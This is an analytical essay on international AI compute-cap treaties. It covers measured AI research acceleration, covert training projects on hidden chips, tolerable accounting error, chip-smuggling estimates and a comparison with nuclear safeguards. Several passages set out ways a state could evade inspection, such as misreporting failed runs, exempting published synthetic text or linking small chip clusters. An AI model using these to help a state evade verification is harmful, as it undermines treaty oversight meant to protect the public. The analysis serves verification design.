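By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of the work at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents finished research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better.

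The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for running models. OpenAI's interviewees still criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

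Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, which is a looser standard than completing the task without help. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Neither company's figures show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR looked for that effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace on well-defined tasks (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).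 They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

The interval understates the doubt. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR had no control group, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the evidence. Still, the result surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

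Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace as a threshold if AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

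### From a doubled pace to a labor multiplier

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied the supply of research labor by much more than two. Progress comes partly from compute, which AI research does not speed up, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. If methods depend equally on labor and experimental compute, their rate of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labor. After months of faster progress, researchers have also used up more of the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses that the labor multiplier is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

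The size of the increase depends on how much labor matters. With OpenAI's α of 0.67 instead of 0.5, the four- to ninefold increase falls to roughly three- to fivefold. The self-reports fit the higher range better, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But the extrapolation is for a company whose compute is also growing quickly. A treaty cap on compute would remove part of the growth that has so far offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

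The same figures allow a rough estimate of what a small excess would add through feedback. Suppose AI's contribution to research labor rose steadily from almost nothing to tenfold over the 24 ECI points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

A violator with a 2x excess has a model about 2.8 points better than its rivals'. That model would provide 30 percent more research labor from the same chips, so the violator's methods would improve about 14 percent faster under Cotra's square-root assumption. If permitted methods improve 5.9x a year, the violator's methods would be about 28 percent better than permitted ones after a year, increasing its advantage from 2x to 2.6x. A 10x excess would provide 2.4 times the labor and speed up research by 55 percent, increasing the advantage from 10x to about 26x after a year if the violator could keep its discoveries secret.

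At this rate, a tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies research labor by 2.4, far below the factor of 37 needed for a runaway process. But the calculation covers a period in which people still do much of the work, and the parts they do limit the benefit of automating the rest. Once AI can do those parts too, a few more points could add far more labor. Premise 5 therefore looks roughly right for a 2x excess today, but it could fail if the excess lets the violator finish automating research first.

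### A covert model may not be the best researcher available

A new model speeds up research only if it is better than the models researchers would otherwise use. Under the MIRI draft's cap, a state training at ten times the limit would need about two and a half years of progress in methods to match a pre-treaty model like GPT-6 Astra. Until then, the violator would use pre-treaty models for its research, as would any rival free to do research, so exceeding the cap would add nothing to the violator's research labor.

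Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the covert model would be the world's most capable AI researcher as soon as it finished training. The risk that a small excess of compute compounds through automated research is therefore a more serious worry under a high cap than under a low one, at least in a treaty's early years.

AI agents that do research also need chips. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, that money would pay for 50 of them around the clock. List prices include a profit, so the true number is smaller. A covert team of 200 people working this way could still need up to 10,000 H100-equivalents for its agents. Those chips couldn't run experiments or train the final model at the same time.

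### The covert project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, contains the fullest public model of a covert project. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The two countries also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

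The scenario assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently. It could then obtain an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Most other chips are easy to find, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the share that governments could trace at 98.5 percent. The median estimate for the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for later detection.

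In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, when the world has about 200 million. About half of the world's total goes to AI research and development, so the covert project has 0.5 percent as much compute as the permitted researchers and progresses slowly as a result. The creators are very confident that no covert project would survive until 2040, because lie detectors and better verification methods would expose it. They are less sure that inspectors would find one without those inventions.

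At 40 percent of peak speed, 500,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap, in about 14 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, a run twice that size would take about four months. So a state with that many chips could train a model well above the cap while doing a tiny fraction of the world's research.

Whether the covert team would keep its lead depends on how much of the permitted research it can use. If all of that research is public, as in *AI 2040*, the team starts from the same methods as everyone else and adds its own discoveries. Even if none of its experiments duplicated public ones, it would have only 0.5 percent more research to draw on, so it would keep the advantage from its larger training run but could hardly add to it.

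If permitted developers keep their methods secret, the covert team has to do its own research and can fall behind. Suppose it has a fraction s of their research compute and the same fraction of their other resources. Its long-run advantage in effective compute is then R × s^0.95, where R is the excess ratio of its final training run. It stays ahead only if R × s^0.95 is greater than 1.

| Excess ratio of the final run | Research compute needed to stay ahead | Long-run position with 0.5 percent |
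|---|---|---|
| 2x | 48% of the permitted total | about 77 times behind |
| 10x | 9% | 15 times behind |
| 100x | 0.8% | 1.5 times behind |

A violator with 0.5 percent of the permitted research compute would eventually fall behind, even if it trained at 100x the cap. Its own research would be too slow to help, so its lead would shrink at roughly the pace of permitted progress. If that pace were 5.9x a year, a 10x lead would last about 16 months, the same as for a state that did no research.

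This calculation treats permitted developers as a single team. If ten equal companies kept their work secret from one another, each would have only 20 times the covert project's research compute. A 10x violator would still end up behind, but a 100x violator would stay almost six times ahead of each company in effective compute.

### Treaties that also limit research

A per-model cap leaves permitted developers free to use most of their chips for research, which helps them catch up with a violator. Other agreements would take that freedom away. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies shift compute away from work that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, such work takes 66 percent of compute without the policy and 20 percent with it.

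If this happened across the 200 million chips in the scenario, a covert project with 500,000 chips would go from 0.4 percent to 1.25 percent of the permitted research compute. In the table above, that is enough to move a 100x violator from falling behind to staying ahead. The limit would slow the whole field, as intended, but it would also strengthen the relative position of a state that ignored it.

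The MIRI draft goes further by restricting algorithmic research directly. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have 625 times as much compute as the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. If the restrictions worked, the covert team might be the only serious AI research program in the world. Its lead would grow for as long as it stayed hidden, even if its first model was no better than existing models. Premise 5 is therefore least secure under the treaties that do most to slow progress. But those treaties also aim to leave a violator with far fewer hidden chips, which would make its lead take longer to become dangerous.

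*AI 2040* handles this trade-off by limiting research on algorithms while letting the world's compute grow. It argues that algorithms leak to covert projects but compute doesn't, so progress that depends on large numbers of chips is harder for a small secret team to copy. A compute cap instead restricts the input that a covert project lacks, while developers keep improving the algorithms it can steal. *AI 2040* still counts a version based on restricting compute among the handful of plans it considers competitive with its own, partly because governments could enforce it more easily.

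### Objections to the covert project model

The estimate of slow covert progress depends on compute remaining the main driver of research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers will probably discover a far more efficient learning algorithm that runs on modest hardware. Another made the same point by calculating that if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a project with 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million artificial minds at human speed, provided somebody knew how to build them.

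Nobody knows, and a covert project with 0.5 percent of the research compute is unlikely to find out first. The danger is greater if permitted researchers make the discovery and publish it, since the covert team could then use it without limits. Keeping the discovery within the two governments wouldn't solve the problem because, as another reader pointed out, both could then run such systems in secret, and each would have to trust the other not to.

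The model may also overstate the covert project's strength. Chips wear out, and a project that can't buy replacements will lose computing power every year while permitted developers add more. Even a superior AI needs factories to turn its ideas into weapons, and other states could see those factories and bomb them. That protection is weaker in *AI 2040*, where the agreement lets advanced robots and data centers spread, than in a world that has dismantled its AI industry. Yet one of the scenario's creators thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in *AI 2040* and might give a real one in the dismantled world, where rivals would have nothing comparable. Both arguments can be right, because a covert AI could act more easily in *AI 2040* but would also face stronger rivals there.

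Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He also discusses Davidson's criticism that the plan builds up "dry tinder", an enormous stock of chips that companies and governments could quickly redirect to the research the agreement had held back if it collapsed. A covert lead of a few months would then matter much more, because whoever held it would start the renewed race with better methods and could soon apply them at full scale.

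AI's capabilities when an agreement begins also matter. *AI 2040* has its agreement start a year before AI can fully automate programming, and considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI can do so. A state that signs that late already has AIs that can do research, and can copy them onto its hidden chips before inspectors arrive.

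## How much accounting error a cap can tolerate

A model's test scores are weak evidence of how much compute its developer used, so inspectors have to count compute directly, from chip records and hardware inventories. The accounting error is the gap between the compute they can account for and the compute that exists or has been used. An error is tolerable if a state that exploited all of it would gain too little capability to matter.

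### From a tolerable gap to a tolerable ratio

On Ho's capability scale, a state that trains with R times the permitted compute gains k × ln(R) units, where k is the compute slope. Solving for R gives the largest excess ratio a government can accept:

R* = exp(δ / k).

Here δ is the largest capability gap the government would tolerate. Suppose it would accept a rival's lead equal to three months of progress in an uncapped race. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year without a cap, so δ is about 0.14 units, the size of the gap between o3 and GPT-5. At the average slope of 0.168, R* is about 2.3x. It is 3.1x at the flattest slope among the three Llama families and 2.0x at the steepest. Under a cap, permitted developers would need five or six months to close a gap of size δ.

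This calculation assumes the violator has the same methods as everyone else. If it also has R times its rivals' research compute and staff, and keeps its discoveries secret, its long-run advantage in effective compute is R^1.95. The tolerable ratio is then 2.3^(1/1.95), or about 1.5x. If AI systems do all the research, the tolerable ratio falls to about 1.3x, even if better methods increase only the number of AI researchers and not their quality. If the process becomes runaway, no lasting excess is tolerable.

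| Largest acceptable lead (uncapped progress) | δ (units) | Tolerable ratio | Range over the three Llama slopes | With compounding (R^1.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 1.3x | 1.3x to 1.5x | 1.15x |
| 3 months | 0.14 | 2.3x | 2.0x to 3.1x | 1.5x |
| 6 months | 0.28 | 5.1x | 4.0x to 9.9x | 2.3x |
| 12 months | 0.55 | 26x | 16x to 98x | 5.4x |

Doubling δ squares the tolerable ratio, so the choice of δ matters more than the uncertainty about the slope. Governments have already tolerated fairly large gaps: Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and a δ of seven months would allow an excess of almost 7x. But Claude Mythos Preview was also roughly seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits when it went from rare successes to frequent ones. A government that worries mainly about network attacks would probably want a smaller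 δ than one that worries about general economic strength.

A tolerance of 2.3x is also close to the smallest excess that tests can reliably detect. Even with two well-measured models built by the same recipe, the excess would have to be about 2.4x for inspectors to catch four violations in five. Enforcing a tolerance of 1.5x would therefore depend on accurate accounts alone.

### Errors in a declared run

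The European Union already asks developers to count training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risks. The developer must then notify the authorities, evaluate the model and protect it from theft. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate within 30 percent.

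A developer that reports 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.3 × 10^24. The extra 30 percent is worth 0.168 × ln 1.3, or 0.04 capability units. That is about one ECI point, one month of uncapped progress, or a third of the gap in the three-month example. Errors in opposite directions create a larger gap. If two states both report 10^24 FLOP, but one used 1.3 × 10^24 and the other 0.7 × 10^24, the first used 1.9 times as much compute, which is worth 0.10 units.

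The Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, one model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At half of a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other uses the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission, finds that the two methods give similar results when developers disclose everything. Even the simple formula comes close, giving 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count of operations. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. An error that large amounts to 0.12 units, almost the whole three-month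 tolerance.

Much of the guessing concerns what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent in language-model training. The number format also matters, because chips typically perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Commission counts every operation equally at any precision. An inspector who knows the chips and the hours but assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smaller format when several kinds of work share the same chips, so that any mistake is an overestimate. They also point out that nobody can currently measure a chip's utilization separately for each program it runs, so a state might run a secret job on the same chips as a declared one.

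To catch false reports, Erben and colleagues would require both estimates from every developer and investigate large differences. A developer that understated its chip-hours would also have to understate the size of its model or training set. With good records, measurement error alone should stay well within a 2.3x tolerance.

### What counts as training compute

Developers can measure compute perfectly and still report very different totals, because they disagree about what to count. The table compares the Commission's rules with the recommendations of Erben and colleagues. The last column gives the ratio of the total with the compute in question to the total without it.

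| Compute in question | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Ratio between the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private training text, all of it used | Count it | Leave it out | 1.3x |
| Generating private training text, one token in ten used | Count it, including the discarded text | Leave it out | 4.3x |
| Ten equal models combined into one sparse model | Add all ten | Count only the largest | 10x |
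| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | Leave them out | Leave them out | No fixed limit |

The figures for generated text assume that the generating model is as large as the one being trained. If the developer discards nine tokens in ten, then for each token it keeps, it uses 20 FLOP per parameter on generation and 6 on training, so the disputed generation compute is more than three times the training compute. Erben and colleagues would leave generation out of the count because synthetic text, like human text, is easy to reuse in other runs, and an auditor often can't tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

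The European Commission makes an exception for generated text that is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under a treaty with the same exception, a state could use a huge amount of compute to generate text, publish it, and train on it without counting that compute toward its total. Its rivals could also train on the text, so the state would lose most of its advantage over them, but everyone could build more capable models under the cap.

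There is also disagreement about how to count the compute of reused models. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because they expect the combination mainly to draw on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this by combining several large models with a slightly larger one, so that only the largest counts. The true gain in capability probably corresponds to a figure between the two totals, since ten models that learned separately are unlikely to equal one model trained ten times as long.

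Both sets of rules also don't count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Distillation might triple effective compute, so a developer that reports its compute honestly could gain more from it than from a 2.3x violation.

Leaving out failed runs makes sense for the AI Act, whose threshold identifies models that deserve extra scrutiny. People learned from the failed runs, but the final model contains none of their computation. In a treaty, the same rule lets a state train ten models at the cap, keep the best one and report a tenth of the compute it used. The state could also report a successful run as a failure and keep the parameters. Inspectors could confirm that the chips had done the computation, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the parameters.

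These errors multiply. If the tolerance is 2.3x, a 30 percent measurement error leaves 1.7x for other errors, and a dispute over generated text worth 1.3x reduces that to 1.3x. Together, those two errors would exceed a tolerance of 1.5x. Negotiators can settle most of the disputes in advance by writing precise definitions, but Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to find methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

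### Chips that nobody declared

Errors in declared runs are mostly factors of one to ten, whatever the cap. But the compute that undeclared chips can produce depends on how many there are and how long they run, not on the cap.

Suppose a state has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 98.5 percent of them. The missing 1.5 percent is 150,000 chips. If they run for a year at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, they perform

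150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a single run on those chips would have an excess ratio of 1.9x, worth 0.11 capability units, which is within the three-month tolerance. Under a cap of 10^24, the same run would have an excess ratio of 1,900x, worth about 1.27 units, which is more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Cap (FLOP) | Excess ratio from 150,000 hidden chips in a year | Time they need to reach the cap | Hidden chips that stay within 2.3x for a year | Share of a 10-million-chip fleet |
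|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,900x | 5 hours | 180 | 0.0018% |
| 10^25 | 190x | 2 days | 1,800 | 0.018% |
| 10^27 | 1.9x | 6 months | 180,000 | 1.8% |

Inspectors would have to account for all but 180 of 10 million chips to enforce the lowest cap to a tolerance of 2.3x. Scher and colleagues, whose MIRI draft sets that cap, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 180 H100s would cost less than $6 million, which a small company could afford. Under the highest cap, inspectors could fail to account for 180,000 chips, which would cost over $5 billion.

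Premise 1 of MARGINAL, that the excess is modest, therefore depends on how high the cap is. Under a cap of 10^27, it is plausible even if inspectors miss more than one chip in a hundred, because developers usually finish a training run in two to four months, and the 150,000 hidden chips would not reach that cap in three. Under a cap of 10^24, the premise fails unless the accounts are almost perfect or something else stops the state from using the chips.

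The violator's initial advantage would be much smaller than 1,900x, because the MIRI draft lets states keep their existing models. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, so a covert run of 1.9 × 10^27 would at first have about 1.9 times the compute of the best model its rivals could use. If methods then improved 5.9x a year and the violator retrained with the latest ones, its effective compute would be 11 times Astra's after one year and 66 times after two. Its rivals could apply the same methods only to runs of 10^24 FLOP, so they would need almost four years of improvements to match Astra. By then, the violator would have the full 1,900x advantage. If the draft's restrictions on algorithmic research worked perfectly and methods stopped improving, the advantage would stay at 1.9x. Under a low cap, controlling research is therefore much more important when chip accounting is weak.

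A fixed percentage error also becomes more serious as chip fleets grow. The median estimate in *AI 2040* is 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, which could perform 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or 19 times the highest proposed cap. Even the low end of the scenario's range, 0.1 percent of the world's compute, would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 2.5 times that cap in a year.

Undeclared compute can also come from chips that inspectors have located. If inspectors know where every chip is but can explain only 98.5 percent of the chip-hours, the unexplained hours add up to the same 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP. These hours are harder to use than missing chips, because a large training run needs many chips working together for weeks, not idle minutes scattered over thousands of data centers. Inspectors could therefore accept a larger error in chip-hours than in the number of chips if the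 unexplained hours were widely scattered.

### What smuggling suggests about missing chips

No treaty has tested how well inspectors can count AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. That many chips could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak speed.

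Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sold and allowed for deals outside that market, which gave a median of about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but they share some evidence, and one seller's yearly sales could be anywhere from a few hundred to thousands of chips.

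The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that authorities and journalists detect 25 percent, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It bases the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A treaty's inspectors would also have to assume what share of violations they miss.

An inspector would look for a shortfall much like the one reported at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. Epoch AI treats them as up to 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be newer and faster chips. In a year, 111,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP by 40 percent.

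Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. China's total compute is also uncertain, so an inspector can't know what percentage of it is unaccounted for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the total an open question and tries to estimate it by counting chips from every known source.

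*AI 2040* estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave 1.5 percent untraced. That is half of what Epoch AI's figure of 3 percent of the world stock would suggest. The lower figure is plausible under a treaty because tracing would be easier than it is today, when selling restricted chips is legal inside China and American officials can't search Chinese data centers. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan in which the United States and China would trace existing chips through the customer records of designers and manufacturers, place auditors in the factories, and move all the chips to data centers that each side can inspect.

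Those records work best for chips that haven't been made yet. For older chips, they identify only the first buyer, which in several smuggling cases was a front company. CNAS (2025) suggests the United States require chip owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. That would show which chips had disappeared and who had sold them. But commercial smugglers may be easier to catch than a government that hides chips on its own territory, because smugglers have to advertise to customers.

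Smuggled chips are also less dangerous than a covert stock of the same size. Sellers told reporters about orders of dozens or hundreds of chips, and occasionally thousands, so many chips probably went to separate buyers. A state that wanted to train one large model would have to collect them, which would make them easier to find. This dispersal would offer little protection under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a single order of 2,000 H100s could reach the cap in about two weeks.

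### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also tracks material unaccounted for, which is

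opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurement and no theft, the result would be zero. In practice, some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. At a large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections to check that nobody has removed anything.

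A compute treaty could define a significant quantity in chip-years. With a tolerance of 2.3x, a significant quantity would be about 180,000 H100-years under a cap of 10^27 FLOP and 180 under a cap of 10^24. As with the plutonium plant, a 1 percent error in a fleet of 10 million chips would be about half a significant quantity under the higher cap, but over 500 under the lower one.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a careful inventory could in principle be exact. Any unexplained gap would then come from bad records, breakage or deliberate diversion rather than measurement error.

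The comparison fails in several other ways. Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, and a state with half of it has no bomb. Compute has no such threshold, and a state with half of a significant quantity gets a model only 0.12 units weaker. The significant quantity of compute also depends on where negotiators set δ and the cap. If methods improve 5.9x a year, the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls by the same factor each year, while the significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kilograms.

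Hidden chips can also train one model after another, whereas plutonium in one bomb cannot be used in the next. The owner of a trained model can copy it to other sites and keep using it even if inspectors seize the chips that trained it.

Timing is perhaps the most serious difference. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state needs time to turn it into a weapon. The 150,000 hidden chips would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in five hours, so monthly inspections could detect the violation only after it was complete. Under a cap of 10^27, the same chips would need six months, so inspectors visiting monthly would have several chances to interrupt the run.

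### Safety margins, hardware limits and moving caps

Negotiators can allow for errors in declared training compute by setting the legal limit below the highest amount they would accept. If that amount is 10^24 FLOP and true compute may be 30 percent higher than reported, the limit should be 10^24 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A compliant developer then loses only 0.04 capability units. Halving the limit to allow for a twofold error lowers capability by about 3 ECI points.

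Lowering the legal limit to leave a safety margin does not constrain training on hidden chips, because their owner ignores the limit. A lower limit also weakens the permitted models, which increases the covert model's lead. The margin therefore helps if the cap is meant to keep every declared model below a dangerous level, but hurts slightly if the cap is meant to keep any state from getting ahead.

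This distinction also matters when choosing between a high cap and a low one. If 150,000 chips are missing for a year, the lowest cap that keeps a violator within 2.3x of permitted models is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. For the hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, that cap is between 6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. By this standard, caps of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that they want to prevent superintelligence, whoever builds it, and that a hidden run of 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP is equally dangerous under every cap. A low cap at least rules out dangerous training in the declared data centers, which hold nearly all the chips.

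Their draft therefore also limits any group of chips outside monitored facilities to 16 H100s. Coalition governments would look for larger hidden groups through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. But a dozen groups of 16 chips connected over the internet could exceed the cap by 2.3x in about a year if the distance between them did not slow training. The draft would still prohibit the run, but inspectors could not detect it by looking for large data centers.

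Governments could also shrink the whole fleet. But at an error of 1.5 percent, they would have to shrink it to 12,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the number of chips OpenAI used to train Astra, to leave as few as 180 missing. Dismantling declared chips would also leave any hidden ones intact. If a state hid 150,000 of its 10 million chips before the treaty and then dismantled 99 percent of the others, its hidden chips would outnumber its declared ones. A hardware limit works best if it starts early and covers new production, so that hidden chips aren't replaced as they wear out.

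The remaining option is to move the cap. Erben and colleagues consider regular reviews and a threshold that stays a factor of ten below the largest known training run, though their purpose is to choose which models regulators examine. They warn that companies could disclose runs strategically to influence a threshold tied to the largest known run. A rising cap makes a fixed stock of hidden chips less important. If the cap started at 10^27 FLOP and rose fivefold a year, the 150,000 chips would give an excess of 1.9x in the first year but would fall well short of the cap in the second. From a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the excess would take just over four years to shrink from 1,900x to 2.3x. The drawback is that permitted models become more powerful every year, which the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

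*AI 2040* accepts that drawback and sets a ceiling on capability that rises over time in both countries at once. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but the same chips would exceed a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

A cap that falls 5.9-fold a year, to hold permitted capability constant, would instead shrink the tolerable error. Starting from a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a fleet of 10 million chips, the tolerable share of missing chips would fall from 1.8 percent to 0.3 percent after one year and 0.05 percent after two. Inspectors would have to become about six times as accurate every year to stay within that limit.
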